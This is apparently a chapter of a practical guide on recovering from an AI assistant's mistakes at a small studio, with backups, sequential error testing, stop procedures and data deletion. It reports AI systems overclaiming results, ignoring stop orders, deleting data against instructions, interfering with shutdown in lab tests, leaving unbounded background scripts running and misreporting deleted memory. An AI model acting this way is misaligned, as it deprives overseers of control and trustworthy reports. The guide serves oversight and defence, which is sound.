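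Delayed sending gives people a little longer to catch a mistake. A harness could hold approved messages for 15 minutes. That is much more useful than Gmail's maximum of 30 seconds, because a designer may remember a detail after approving a reply. The delay doesn't help if nobody looks at the message again.

### Whether the assistant should make the repair

An assistant that has made a mistake may offer to fix it, as Baude's did. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard can return to an earlier state. They took tasks an agent had completed, pushed the agent off course partway through and let it try to recover. They then replayed the rest of the original actions and checked whether the task still ended correctly and whether the screen matched.

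Agents left to continue on their own rarely returned to an earlier state. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success, and EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, had an average success rate below 1%. Explicitly telling agents to return to a particular state raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but no agent recovered every time.

Failed repairs could also lead to new mistakes. In one case, an agent began scrolling as if it had reopened a font menu, although another window covered the menu. When Bang and colleagues added recovery attempts to full tasks, the two stronger general models did slightly better and two specialised ones slightly worse. These differences were about as large as the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of whether recovery attempts help or harm overall.

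The tests involved undoing recent steps on a screen, not restoring a mailbox, and newer models may do better. The studio still has little reason to let the assistant repair its own mistake unsupervised, especially while nobody knows what caused it.

The assistant can still help by suggesting what to do. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ten recovery plans for each problem, and a small model trained on people's preferences chose one. People preferred the resulting repairs to those Claude made alone an estimated 67% of the time. At the studio, the assistant could write several plans without carrying any out, and the owner could choose one.

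In one of the test problems, an agent posts a spreadsheet of confidential employee information in a company's general chat channel instead of the accounting team's private one. In the repair described, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team has access to the spreadsheet, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned. Deleting the message alone could have left the file open to anyone who had saved the link.

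People comparing written plans generally favoured fast, narrowly targeted repairs over more thorough ones. But they often disagreed about which plan was better, and their preferences don't show which repair would work best. A quick repair can leave the cause in place. The studio should start with targeted repairs to limit the damage, then fix the cause before the assistant resumes work.

### A recovery procedure

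With the assistant stopped, the owner or deputy takes these steps:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the action log and leave the trash alone. Nobody should tidy up until the list of affected items is complete.
2. **List the damage from outside records.** Check the trash, sent mail, calendar and file history instead of relying on the assistant's account. Record where each item was before the mistake.
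3. **Contain disclosures.** End access to wrongly shared files, and change any password or revoke any key that may have leaked. This comes before restoring files, because more people may see the information while access stays open.
4. **Warn people who may act on a mistake.** Phone the contractor who might build from the wrong drawing or the client who might travel on the wrong day.
5. **Write down every deadline.** Restore the items that will expire first.
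6. **Restore a few items as a trial.** Where possible, put them in a separate folder so that they don't overwrite work done since the mistake.
7. **Restore the rest and check the result.** Compare it with the list, then use it for an ordinary task.
8. **Compensate for what remains.** Correct the wrong messages in writing and record what the studio promised to do.
9. **Fix the cause.** Remove the permission, memory entry or instruction behind the mistake before turning the assistant back on.

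Restoring everything to last night's state would also discard the designers' own work from today. The owner should restore only the affected items unless the damage is too widespread to separate from that work.

The check in step 7 should involve using the restored items, because they can look right and still be broken. Bang and colleagues point out that a screen can look the same after a hidden settings file has changed. Similarly, a restored project folder may have the right number of drawings but broken links between them. Opening and printing a drawing is a better test than counting files.

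### Backups the assistant can't damage

A backup is useful only if it survives the mistake it should fix. Git, for example, normally keeps its history in the project folder, where an agent with full access can delete it along with the files. Git also leaves out any file the user has told it to ignore. The studio should keep its backups in a separate account that the assistant can't sign in to.

The time between backups determines how much work the studio can lose. With a backup every night, a mistake late in the afternoon could destroy a full day's changes. If that is too much, the studio can back up active projects at lunchtime as well.

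The studio also has to keep backups for longer than a mistake might go unnoticed. If each backup replaces the last, a damaged drawing will overwrite the good copy the next night. In the study of public reports, 10% of the cases where the user's awareness was known were discovered only later. The studio's weekly sample could take five weeks to include an error that affects 2% of actions, so two months is a reasonable minimum for keeping dated backups.

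The backup should include email. A monthly export of the project mailbox would protect older messages if someone emptied the trash, but a weekly export would miss far fewer recent ones.

### A restore drill with 205 emails

Many owners try to restore a backup for the first time when they urgently need it. A drill shows beforehand whether the backup works and how long restoring it takes. The studio can practise with a test Gmail account holding 600 harmless messages under six project labels.

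The third designer saves a list of the messages and their labels, then deletes 200 that the studio needs, to simulate an assistant clearing an inbox as Summer Yue's did. The designer also deletes 50 newsletters that belong in the trash and sends five wrong messages to the team's own addresses. The owner and deputy then have to find and repair the damage.

They deal with the five sent messages first, because other people may be about to act on them. This table puts them in order of urgency:

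| Wrong message | What the studio does | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A link to one client's drawings, sent to another client | Ends access, asks the recipient to delete any copies and tells both clients | Whatever the recipient has already seen |
| An old drawing, attached to an email to a contractor | Phones to stop any work based on it, then sends the current version | Work already done from the old drawing |
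| A quotation with a price that is too low | Phones the client and withdraws the quotation in writing | An acceptance the client has already sent, which may need legal advice |
| The wrong date for a meeting | Phones the client and sends the right date | Plans the client has already changed |
| An internal note about a late payment, sent to the client | Phones to apologise | The client having read it |

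In the drill, the designers write down what they would say on the phone rather than calling anyone. The first two messages show why links are safer than attachments, because the studio can disable a link but can't remove an attachment from the contractor's mailbox.

The owner then opens the trash, finds 250 messages, and compares them with the saved list to separate the 200 that the studio needs from the newsletters. The owner moves ten back as a trial and opens them to check the text and attachments.

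To recover deleted messages in Gmail, the owner selects them and chooses where to move them. The 200 messages belong to six projects, so the owner needs at least six moves and has to know which project each message came from. If the assistant's action log doesn't record the label each message had before deletion, the owner will find that out during the drill.

Afterwards, the owner compares the mailbox with the saved list again. If the mailbox contains only 197 of the 200 messages, the comparison shows which three are missing. A designer then uses the mailbox to answer an ordinary question, such as which date a client last agreed to.

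If moving each deleted message back takes ten seconds, the 200 take about 33 minutes. If each wrong message takes 15 minutes to investigate and correct, the five take 75 minutes. The studio would therefore spend more than twice as long on the five sent emails as on the 200 deleted ones, and it might still lose a client over the sent ones.

The studio should repeat the drill every three months and whenever it changes its email service, storage plan or backup method. If it uses Google Workspace, it should occasionally delete a few test messages permanently and have the administrator restore them. Each time, the team should record how long the repair took and what it couldn't recover. If the team repeatedly can't restore a type of file, the assistant should lose permission to change or delete files of that type until the backup works.

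## Deciding whether to keep, restrict or retire the assistant

After repairing a mistake, the studio has to decide whether to keep the assistant's current permissions, restrict them or retire the assistant. Suspending it for a day or two gives the designers time to choose.

### When to suspend and when to count

Some problems call for suspending the assistant the same day, because another hour of access could make them worse. The owner can learn little from other problems until they have counted them for several weeks.

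| Ground | Example at the studio | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent small errors | Drawings in the wrong folder | Keep counting |
| One serious error | One client's drawings go to another | Suspend the permission involved |
| A false account of its actions | It reports sending an email that isn't in the sent folder | Count it as an error, but suspend everything if it altered the log |
| Failure to stop | It keeps deleting after an order to stop | Suspend everything |
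| An unexplained event | A login alert matches nothing in the log | Suspend everything until someone finds the cause |
| New terms from the provider | The provider may train models on client files | Decide before the terms take effect |
| Supervision that costs more than it saves | Reviews and repairs take longer than the work did | Add up the minutes for several weeks |

An unnecessary suspension wastes little time compared with a serious error. In an invented example, the assistant saves the studio 300 minutes over a five-day week, and a serious error loses it 2,400 minutes, one person's working week. A day without the assistant loses 60 minutes, so a suspension that long is worthwhile if it avoids at least a 2.5% chance of a serious error (60 ÷ 2,400). Any of the three designers should be able to suspend the assistant, but the owner and deputy should agree before it resumes.

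False reports alone don't justify retiring the assistant, because they are too common. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) analysed 800 attempts at research tasks by agents running on eight models and found overclaiming in 78%. Those tasks were much harder than filing drawings, so the studio should see fewer false reports. An owner with good outside records loses only a few minutes to a false report. But if the assistant has altered the log, the owner can't trust any later count of its errors.

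A provider's terms can rule out an assistant even if it makes no errors. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that Instinct's terms give it a broad, perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material. A studio that has promised its clients confidentiality can't accept terms like these for client work. Outside services can also change what an assistant can do. Amazon barred Muse from its store in October 2026, and several Instinct users said WhatsApp had banned their accounts, according to The Indian Express' *Instinct fixes WhatsApp disruption* (2026).

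### Counting small errors

An assistant that does a job correctly once may fail at it the next day. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 completed about 78% of a set of ordinary computer tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The owner therefore needs many checks, and a rule for when to stop checking and decide whether to keep, restrict or retire the assistant.

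The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. The owner first chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of deciding wrongly in each case. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) likewise recommends setting minimum results before testing starts, which prevents people from lowering the standard after seeing the results.

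The assistant takes 200 actions a week without approval, and the studio applies the test to a random sample of them. It treats an error rate of 1% (two errors a week) as acceptable and 5% (ten a week) as unacceptable. It accepts a 5% risk of restricting an assistant whose true error rate is 1%, and the same risk of keeping one whose true error rate is 5%.

After each check, the owner updates a ratio that starts at 1 and measures how much better a 5% error rate explains the results than a 1% rate does:

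- An error multiplies the ratio by 5 (0.05 ÷ 0.01).
- A clean check multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95 ÷ 0.99).
- The studio restricts the assistant if the ratio reaches 19 (0.95 ÷ 0.05), and keeps its permissions if the ratio falls to 1/19.

One error counts as much as about 39 clean checks (ln 5 ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95)). The owner can keep a score that starts at zero, adding 39 for each error and subtracting 1 for each clean check. The owner restricts the assistant if the score reaches +72 and keeps it if the score falls to −72.

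| Errors found | Restrict if they all fall within the first | Keep if there are no more by check number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 checks | 152 |
| 3 | 48 checks | 192 |
| 4 | 88 checks | 232 |

At 30 checks a week, an assistant that makes no errors passes in the third week. One that makes three errors in the first 48 checks is restricted in the second week. The test takes longest when the true error rate is near 2.5%, because errors and clean checks cancel out in the score. For example, one error in the first week, none in the second and one in the third would leave the score at −10 after 90 checks, close to where it started. If the test is still undecided after about two months, the studio can keep the current permissions but shouldn't widen them.

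The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they catch only 60% of planted errors, a true error rate of 5% will look like 3%, and 1% will look like 0.6%. With those rates in the formula, the assistant needs 121 clean checks instead of 72 to pass.

### Why errors come in clusters

Wald's calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't make the next more likely. But an assistant's errors can share a cause, such as a wrong memory entry that misdirects a dozen drawings.

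One error can also lead to others. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained errors, and that prompting them to check their own work didn't fully solve this. Showing them only the most recent steps helped considerably. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering, so it may matter less with current assistants. Starting a new session after an error is still an easy precaution.

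A bad assistant is more likely to pass the checks if its errors cluster in certain weeks. Suppose one week in four, at random, is bad, and the assistant makes 40 errors in a bad week and none in a good one. Its average error rate is 5%, which the studio considers unacceptable. The first 72 checks have about a 43% chance of being clean, compared with 2.5% if the errors were independent. The owner should therefore act on a "restrict" result immediately, but treat "keep" as provisional until the samples cover eight weeks, since the chance of eight good weeks in a row is about 10%.

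Clustered errors can also make a small fault look like a bad assistant. If one memory entry caused all three errors in the sample, correcting it may solve the problem. The studio can correct the entry, restart the count and have a person approve each filing for a few weeks.

### What a clean record says about serious errors

Serious errors are too rare to count this way. If one action in 2,000 causes serious harm, the chance of 6,000 actions in a row without such an error is about 5% (0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰). The studio therefore needs about 6,000 actions without a serious error, or 20 weeks at 300 actions a week, to rule out a rate above one in 2,000 with 95% confidence. An assistant with exactly this rate would make three serious errors on average in those 20 weeks, but it would have a 55% chance of making none in the first four.

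Shane Mac, a startup chief executive in Nashville, had used SpaceXAI's Grok Bot without trouble since August 2026 when one of his agents posted his bank balances, house-building costs and recurring bills to his company's Slack workplace chat. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great—until they share your bank statement* reports that he had set up one agent for his finances and another for work, and that the agent confused chat groups with similar names. Even at the studio's volume, eight weeks without a serious error would rule out only serious-error rates above about 1 in 800.

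An average can hide rare but severe failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time may cause a catastrophe the other 1%. The studio should likewise never let a low rate of filing errors offset a leaked drawing.

Blocked attempts can provide an earlier warning. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* includes attempted and blocked prohibited actions among its standard measures. If the studio's log shows five refused attempts to share a client's folder, this can alert the owner to a problem with the assistant before any client is harmed. The absence of blocked attempts is weaker evidence of reliability, because the assistant may make a serious error using a permission it has.

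### Whether the assistant still saves time

The table gives the studio's weekly balance in minutes, and all its inputs are invented. The first version of the assistant sends client replies without approval, while the second only drafts them for a person to send. Retiring the assistant would give a balance of zero.

| | Sends on its own | Drafts only |
|---|---|---|
| Work saved | +300 | +240 |
| Review | −60 | −60 |
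| Small errors | −60 | −60 |
| Serious errors | −360 | −36 |
| Balance | −180 | +84 |

If there are ten small errors a week and each takes six minutes to fix, they take up 60 minutes. One serious error in 2,000 actions comes to 0.15 a week, or about one every seven weeks. At 2,400 minutes each, serious errors take up 360 minutes a week on average. In a typical week without a serious error, the first version appears to save the studio three hours. The owner sees the loss only by averaging the time spent on serious errors over all weeks.

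Drafting saves less work, but its balance in the table depends on the assumption that it prevents nine in ten serious errors, which is the most doubtful input. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action blocked only 60% of overreach. If drafting prevented only 60% of serious errors, the rest would take up 144 minutes and the balance would fall from +84 to −24 minutes. Drafting has to prevent at least two thirds of serious errors to break even. Removing the permissions to share folders and delete files would help prevent them.

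If drafting does prevent nine in ten serious errors, letting the assistant send on its own is better only when serious errors happen less than once every 36 weeks. The studio would need about 108 weeks without a serious error to show this with 95% confidence. It can't wait two years, so drafting is the safer choice until it has better evidence.

The studio can replace most of the invented figures with its own. The designers already do some of the assistant's work by hand each week, and timing it would show how much time the assistant saves. They can also spend a month recording how long reviews and corrections take. The full review calendar takes 70 minutes a week instead of 60, which would lower both balances by ten minutes. The cost of a serious error will remain a guess, but it should include whatever the studio owes other people. For example, users are responsible for what Muse does under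 Meta's terms, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

### Restricting before retiring

A restriction works best when the owner can identify the permission that led to an error. Technology YouTuber Matt Robb asked the AI agent Muse to help him sell items on Facebook Marketplace, and it sent his home address to everyone who made an offer. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* explains that the message template included the address and that Robb had ticked "allow always" rather than "allow one time". He could prevent a repeat by changing one setting and keep using the agent.

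Sometimes the owner can't fix a gap in the assistant's approval controls. Annica Benning, a communications professional in San Francisco, told Mint that her assistant, Instinct, works perfectly 90% of the time. But it bought her a bikini she hadn't approved, because the approval link covered only credit cards and Instinct paid with store credit. She can keep it out of shops where she has credit, but only its developers can extend the approval link to store credit. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. An assistant like Benning's could still search for swimsuits if a person did the buying.

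For some errors, the owner may instead need to give a clearer instruction. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote task instructions to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% for the agent using GPT-5 and from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers took the missing details from the tests' grading rules, so an owner may benefit less. Still, if the assistant keeps putting drawings in the wrong folder, the owner should check whether the designers agree on the right one.

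The owner should write down what would end each restriction, such as a new "keep" result from the sequential test. Retirement makes more sense in these cases:

- The terms conflict with a promise to clients, and the provider offers no alternative.
- A serious error happens again after an apparent fix.
- The assistant fails to stop, nobody can find the reason, and it isn't useful with read-only access.
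- The weekly balance is negative even when the assistant only drafts.

### Why an apology isn't a repair

Windows Central reports that the assistant wrote "I'm sorry" and "It won't happen again" after deleting Summer Yue's emails. Mac's agent told him "That's on me". A language model can produce an apology without any change to the permissions, software or instructions that led to the mistake.

Recognising a problem also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

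After a mistake, a new memory entry is better than an apology because the assistant may read it again, but it is weak evidence that the assistant has fixed the problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, point out that accumulating lessons doesn't by itself make an agent better at new tasks. Their method also revised, merged and deleted old lessons, and it used failures confirmed against the correct answers. It reached 80.5% accuracy on one set of financial problems, compared with 70% for an earlier method of adding lessons. Lessons can therefore help if someone verifies and maintains them.

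In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, despite an instruction to make no changes without permission. The agent called this a "catastrophic failure", according to Hindustan Times' *Scary AI incident*. Replit's chief executive said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. This is a real repair because it could prevent the same deletion even if a future agent ignored the same instruction.

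The owner should also check a provider's statement that it has fixed a fault. In late September 2026, a member of the team behind Muse said a strange message reported by one user was a temporary glitch that had been resolved the same day. The Straits Times reports that Meta employees continued to describe similar incidents afterwards. Before restoring the permission, the owner should recreate the situation several times in a test account.

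### Whether a model update resets the record

A provider may respond to complaints by offering a newer model, which may not be much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, varied the wording of instructions and introduced technical faults. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Newer models broke rules less often and were better at judging their own chances of success, but they still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones.

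An update therefore gives the owner some reason to expect fewer violations, but it doesn't show that this assistant will handle the studio's work better. The owner should reset a score of −60 to zero, because the clean checks came from the old model. There is less reason to erase a score of +60, because the errors may have come from memory, instructions or a harness that the update didn't change. Existing restrictions should stay until the new model has passed the test. A past serious error remains relevant until someone shows that the update removed its cause.

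### Deciding without an explanation

Mahesh Vellanki removed Instinct after an unexplained login alert. An alert like this can come from an assistant signing in through its provider's servers, which is harmless, or from an intruder. The alert alone doesn't show that the assistant was at fault, but waiting for proof would leave its access open.

Suppose the studio receives such an alert, and one in 20 of these alerts means an intruder will do serious damage within a day. Leaving access open for that day would lose the studio 120 minutes on average (0.05 × 2,400), while a suspension that prevents the damage would lose it 60. Suspending is the better choice even though the alert is probably harmless. SC Media reports that Instinct's testers complained the assistant was easy to phish, which would be a reason to assume a higher risk.

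During the suspension, the owner compares the alert's time and location with the action log and asks the provider whether the login came from its own systems. If nobody can explain the login, the owner must decide whether to reconnect the assistant. In the hypothetical balance, an assistant that only drafts saves 84 minutes a week, so reconnecting is worthwhile only if the unexplained event adds less than a 3.5% weekly chance of a serious error (84 ÷ 2,400). An owner without a useful log may be unable to get the risk that low. Removing the assistant can then be a sound decision, even if the login later turns out to have been harmless.

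Two Muse incidents reported by The Straits Times show that users can respond more narrowly when they know what caused a problem. One Meta employee received an unexpected reminder to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, so she could switch that permission off. Another employee received two bank balances that weren't his, although he had never shared a bank account with Muse. Meta said many such messages were hallucinations (information the model had made up), but Reuters could not establish whether the information was invented or belonged to other users. The second employee had no obvious permission to remove, so he could be sure of limiting the risk only by suspending the agent.

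### Time already spent

Only future costs and savings should affect the decision to keep or retire an assistant. An owner who has spent 40 hours setting one up may want to keep it because of that work, but the hours are a sunk cost that neither choice can recover. To set them aside, the owner can imagine being offered the same assistant today, free and fully set up, with its full record of errors. An owner who would turn down that offer should retire the current assistant.

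The same reasoning applies to further work on the assistant. If ten more hours of set-up would change the weekly balance from −180 minutes to +84, the studio would recover that time in a little over two weeks compared with leaving the assistant as it is. Compared with retiring it, which would also end the weekly loss, recovery would take about seven weeks (600 ÷ 84). The work is still worthwhile if the improvement is likely and the product will last that long.

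Sometimes it makes sense to stop building an assistant. Jesse Levey, a startup founder in the San Francisco Bay Area, gave up entering his three children's activities into Muse because the information was spread across so many apps. Mint reports that when he asked Claude for a more powerful agent, it suggested hiring a part-time household manager. Claude told him an AI version was possible, but "the build will take months of your attention".

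## Stopping the assistant and closing it down

An order to stop can fail because an assistant's work runs in several places at once. The model chooses actions and the harness carries them out, but programs the assistant started earlier may keep running without either, and outside services accept requests from anyone with a valid token. Each way of stopping the assistant affects only some of these places.

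### What each layer stops

| Layer | What it stops | What can continue | Works from a phone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat message | Whatever the model decides to stop | Everything | Yes |
| Stop command or button | The current task | Background programs, schedules and other sessions | Usually |
| Ending the process | The harness, and with it the model's requests | Separate programs it started; the harness itself, if another program restarts it | Only with remote access set up |
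| Switching off schedules | Future runs | The current task | Usually, for a hosted assistant |
| Revoking access tokens | New requests to that account | Work in other accounts, and use of stored copies | Yes, in a browser |
| Changing passwords and keys | New sign-ins with the old ones | Sessions that are already open, and many tokens | Yes |

An ordinary chat message is a request to the model. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, a message sent during a task "steers" it by default, so the model reads the message at its next turn and decides how to respond. The model may misunderstand the message or give it too little weight. Even an assistant that agrees to stop may carry on. Shapira and colleagues describe an assistant called Ash that announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to mute the channel.

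Revoking a token works even if the model doesn't cooperate, because the email or calendar service checks the token with each request and refuses any request with an invalid one. In laboratory tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. These tests are weak evidence of how often a consumer assistant would do so, but they are another reason to rely on controls outside the model.

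The harness intercepts some chat messages and treats them as commands. OpenClaw aborts the task if the whole message is "stop", "please stop", "halt" or one of about 20 other listed phrases. "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, so it would only steer the task. One of the messages that Summer Yue's assistant ignored, "STOP OPENCLAW", now matches a listed phrase. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a similar system for a beta product that people use by tagging Claude in a conversation. A few exact words that begin with an exclamation mark trigger fixed actions, such as restarting a stuck session, instead of a normal reply.

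In OpenClaw, the command /stop also clears the follow-up messages waiting in that session and stops any helper agents the session started, according to the notes for a code change, *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*. The command doesn't stop programs running in the background. OpenClaw's advice is to ask the agent to end them, so the owner again depends on the model.

OpenClaw also drops the command if the sender isn't on its list of allowed senders, according to a guide on AllThings.How. All three of the studio's designers may pause the assistant, so the owner has to make sure the deputy and the third designer are on that list.

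The owner stops OpenClaw's main process, the Gateway, by running "openclaw gateway stop" on the computer that runs it. If OpenClaw's Mac app manages the Gateway, the owner has to quit the app. The guide recommends then running "openclaw gateway probe". If the output still shows "Reachable: yes", a second copy is running. The owner of a hosted assistant can't end the provider's process and has to use whatever pause or stop control the product offers. Gemini Spark, for instance, has separate buttons for cancelling the task and stopping the browsing.

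Scheduled tasks need their own check because they can start again after everything else has stopped. An assistant that can use the command line may also have created jobs in the computer's scheduler, which won't necessarily appear in the assistant's list of scheduled tasks.

The owner should revoke tokens on the security page of the email or file service instead of relying on a "disconnect" button in the assistant. After revocation, some services still accept already issued tokens until they expire, often for about an hour, so the owner should watch the account during that time. An assistant that signed in through a browser may have no token to revoke, in which case the owner has to sign it out from the account's list of devices and sessions.

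Replacing a credential doesn't always close open connections. GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw that left existing connections open after an owner replaced the token that lets a device connect to the Gateway. The advisory links to a code change and to version 2026.3.31. An owner should install updates and restart the Gateway after changing its credentials.

The quickest way to stop the assistant from a phone is to send the exact stop command and then revoke its access. If the assistant runs on a rented server, the owner may also be able to switch the server off through the hosting company's website. Engadget's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* describes a setting in the Gmail app that turns off Gmail's built-in Gemini features across the account. This setting may not disconnect a separate agent such as Spark.

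### Background programs that outlast the conversation

*Agents of Chaos* shows how a short request can leave something running indefinitely. Its fourth case study began with a false alarm. Two assistants kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop, in four ways:

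1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes and stopped, which was a sensible result.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file and to watch that same file for changes. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had any condition that would end it.
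3. Ash contacted another assistant, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare with its supposed twin. It sorted out the confusion and ended the exchange after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also created a scheduled job that checked for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

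The researchers present this as a waste of resources, but at $10 per million tokens, the reported 60,000 tokens would cost only 60 cents. If an idle assistant used 10,000 tokens for each half-hourly heartbeat, it would use 480,000 a day, about 70 times the conversation's daily use. An owner would therefore be unlikely to notice a loop this slow on the bill.

The two scripts Ash and Flux left behind are more worrying because they don't need the model once they have started, so neither a stop command nor a spending cap would end them. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly said they would waste resources and leave programs running that would be hard to stop later. It then offered to build a larger version and left the existing scripts running.

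An owner can prevent much of this by giving every repeated task an end date or a maximum number of runs. "Check for the client's reply every hour until Friday at 5 pm" is much safer than "keep checking". The end date should be part of the schedule itself where the product allows it. The deputy's monthly check should also cover the programs running on the assistant's computer.

### A one-page emergency procedure

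The studio should print this page and write the web address of each account's security page beside step 2. A designer may need the printed copy when the files are unavailable or only a phone is at hand.

1. Press the stop button, or send the exact stop command as the whole message. Don't explain or argue.
2. Without waiting for an answer, revoke the assistant's access to the account where it is doing damage. If several are affected, start with the one that can reach clients.
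3. End the process at the computer or switch off the server. If neither works, turn off the power. For a hosted assistant, use the pause control.
4. Switch off every schedule, including email triggers.
5. Revoke the remaining tokens and sign the assistant out of any browser sessions.
6. If a password or key may have leaked, change it from a device the assistant can't use.
7. Look for new activity in the sent folder, trash, calendar and files after five minutes and again after an hour.
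8. Tell the other designers what happened and when. Don't uninstall anything or empty the trash.

Turning off the power can damage a file the computer is writing, but this is usually a small loss compared with losing a mailbox. Disconnecting the computer from the internet is gentler and cuts the assistant off from online accounts, but local scripts will keep running and can still delete files on the machine.

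If the owner suspects an intruder, OpenClaw's *Incident response* advises stopping the Gateway, closing it to outside connections and restricting who can message the assistant, and then replacing its credentials. Containment comes first because an intruder who still has access could capture the new credentials too.

Nobody should restart the assistant to ask it what went wrong, because scheduled jobs may resume as soon as the harness starts. The owner can begin the recovery procedure from the log and the accounts instead.

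### Testing the procedure every three months

The test needs a separate account and a task that is easy to watch. The owner asks the assistant to repeatedly add the current time to an online test document, and schedules the same task to run every five minutes. If the assistant can use the command line, the owner also starts a harmless script that writes the time to a local file every few seconds.

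The deputy then starts a stopwatch and follows the printed page, using only a phone. A reasonable target is no new line in the online document after two minutes and no activity anywhere after ten. The owner checks the time of the last entry in each place against these targets and keeps watching for another 15 minutes, long enough for three more scheduled runs.

The targets come from a rough estimate of damage. An assistant that deletes one email every two seconds would delete 60 in two minutes and 300 in ten. But a single command can move hundreds of emails to the trash, so the assistant needs a limit on deletion even if the response is fast.

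The owner should also test the layers one at a time. If the deputy sends the stop command and revokes the token within a few seconds, revocation will block the assistant and hide a failed stop command. Sending the command alone and watching for a minute shows whether it works. The owner can then restart the task and test revocation by itself.

If new lines keep appearing after revocation, the service may still accept the old token until it expires. The owner should write the delay on the page and, for that account, list ending the process before revoking the token. If the deputy fails because of a missing password or an unfamiliar screen, the studio should fix the problem and repeat the test the same week. The third designer should take a turn too, since the owner and deputy may both be away when something goes wrong.

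### Why Instinct still had Claire Vo's email

Revoking access doesn't remove what the assistant has already copied. In August 2026, Claire Vo received an inbox summary three hours after disconnecting Instinct from Google. She confirmed that the connection was off. In posts quoted in Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?*, she wrote that Instinct "keeps copies of these emails in my record for arbitrary searching". Norton sells a competing assistant, but its account agrees with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026).

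Google can refuse Instinct's next request for an email, but only Instinct can delete a copy on its own servers. The assistant told Vo that its copies were in plain text, according to The AI Downside. Another user, Peter Yang, said the assistant wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool in response to public complaints.

The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking such concerns seriously, but its reply didn't explain Vo's case. The version of Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) that followed on 26 August treated revoking access to Google Workspace and deleting the collected data as separate steps. Users could revoke access in the settings or by asking the agent, and delete the data by deleting their Instinct account. Norton quotes terms from 2 September that allowed Instinct to keep using indexed data from a disconnected service unless the user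 followed the instructions for requesting deletion. The policy of 17 November dropped the separate deletion step for Google Workspace data but kept it for data from other services.

An owner who receives a summary after disconnecting the assistant can test whether it still has access to the email account or is using stored copies. They send themselves an email containing an invented word, wait a few minutes and ask the assistant to find that word. If it finds the email, it still has access, and the owner should check for another token or a browser session. If it finds only older emails, it is probably using stored copies. The account's activity page is a second check that doesn't depend on the assistant's answer.

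Deleted information can also survive in the assistant's open session. In another *Agents of Chaos* case, Ash removed researchers' names from its memory files and said the record was gone. A second researcher then caught it acknowledging that it knew one of them, because the current session still contained the whole conversation. This is another reason to end open sessions after deleting memory.

### Asking a provider to erase data

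A delete button may not erase all of a person's data, and the law sometimes gives people a right to have more of it erased. Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase personal data about them, for example when it no longer needs the data. The organisation normally has one month to respond and can take two more for complicated requests. It can refuse if it has to keep the data by law or needs it for a legal claim. The United Kingdom has similar rules. In the United States the right depends largely on the state.

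This right protects people, so it doesn't cover a studio's drawings or price lists unless they contain information about someone. The studio depends on its contract with the provider for files that don't. If the provider handles personal data on the studio's behalf, Article 28 of the regulation requires a contract that makes the provider delete or return the data, as the studio chooses, when the service ends.

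Clients can also ask the studio to erase their personal information, and the studio then has to look in the assistant's memory, transcripts and log as well as the mailbox. The studio may be able to keep a disputed quotation for a legal claim, but probably not an old email about someone's illness.

A useful deletion request to a provider names the account and lists the data to erase: copied emails and files, search indexes, memory, chat history and saved passwords. The owner can also ask when backups will expire and which outside companies hold copies. A written reply gives the owner a record to cite if a deleted email reappears.

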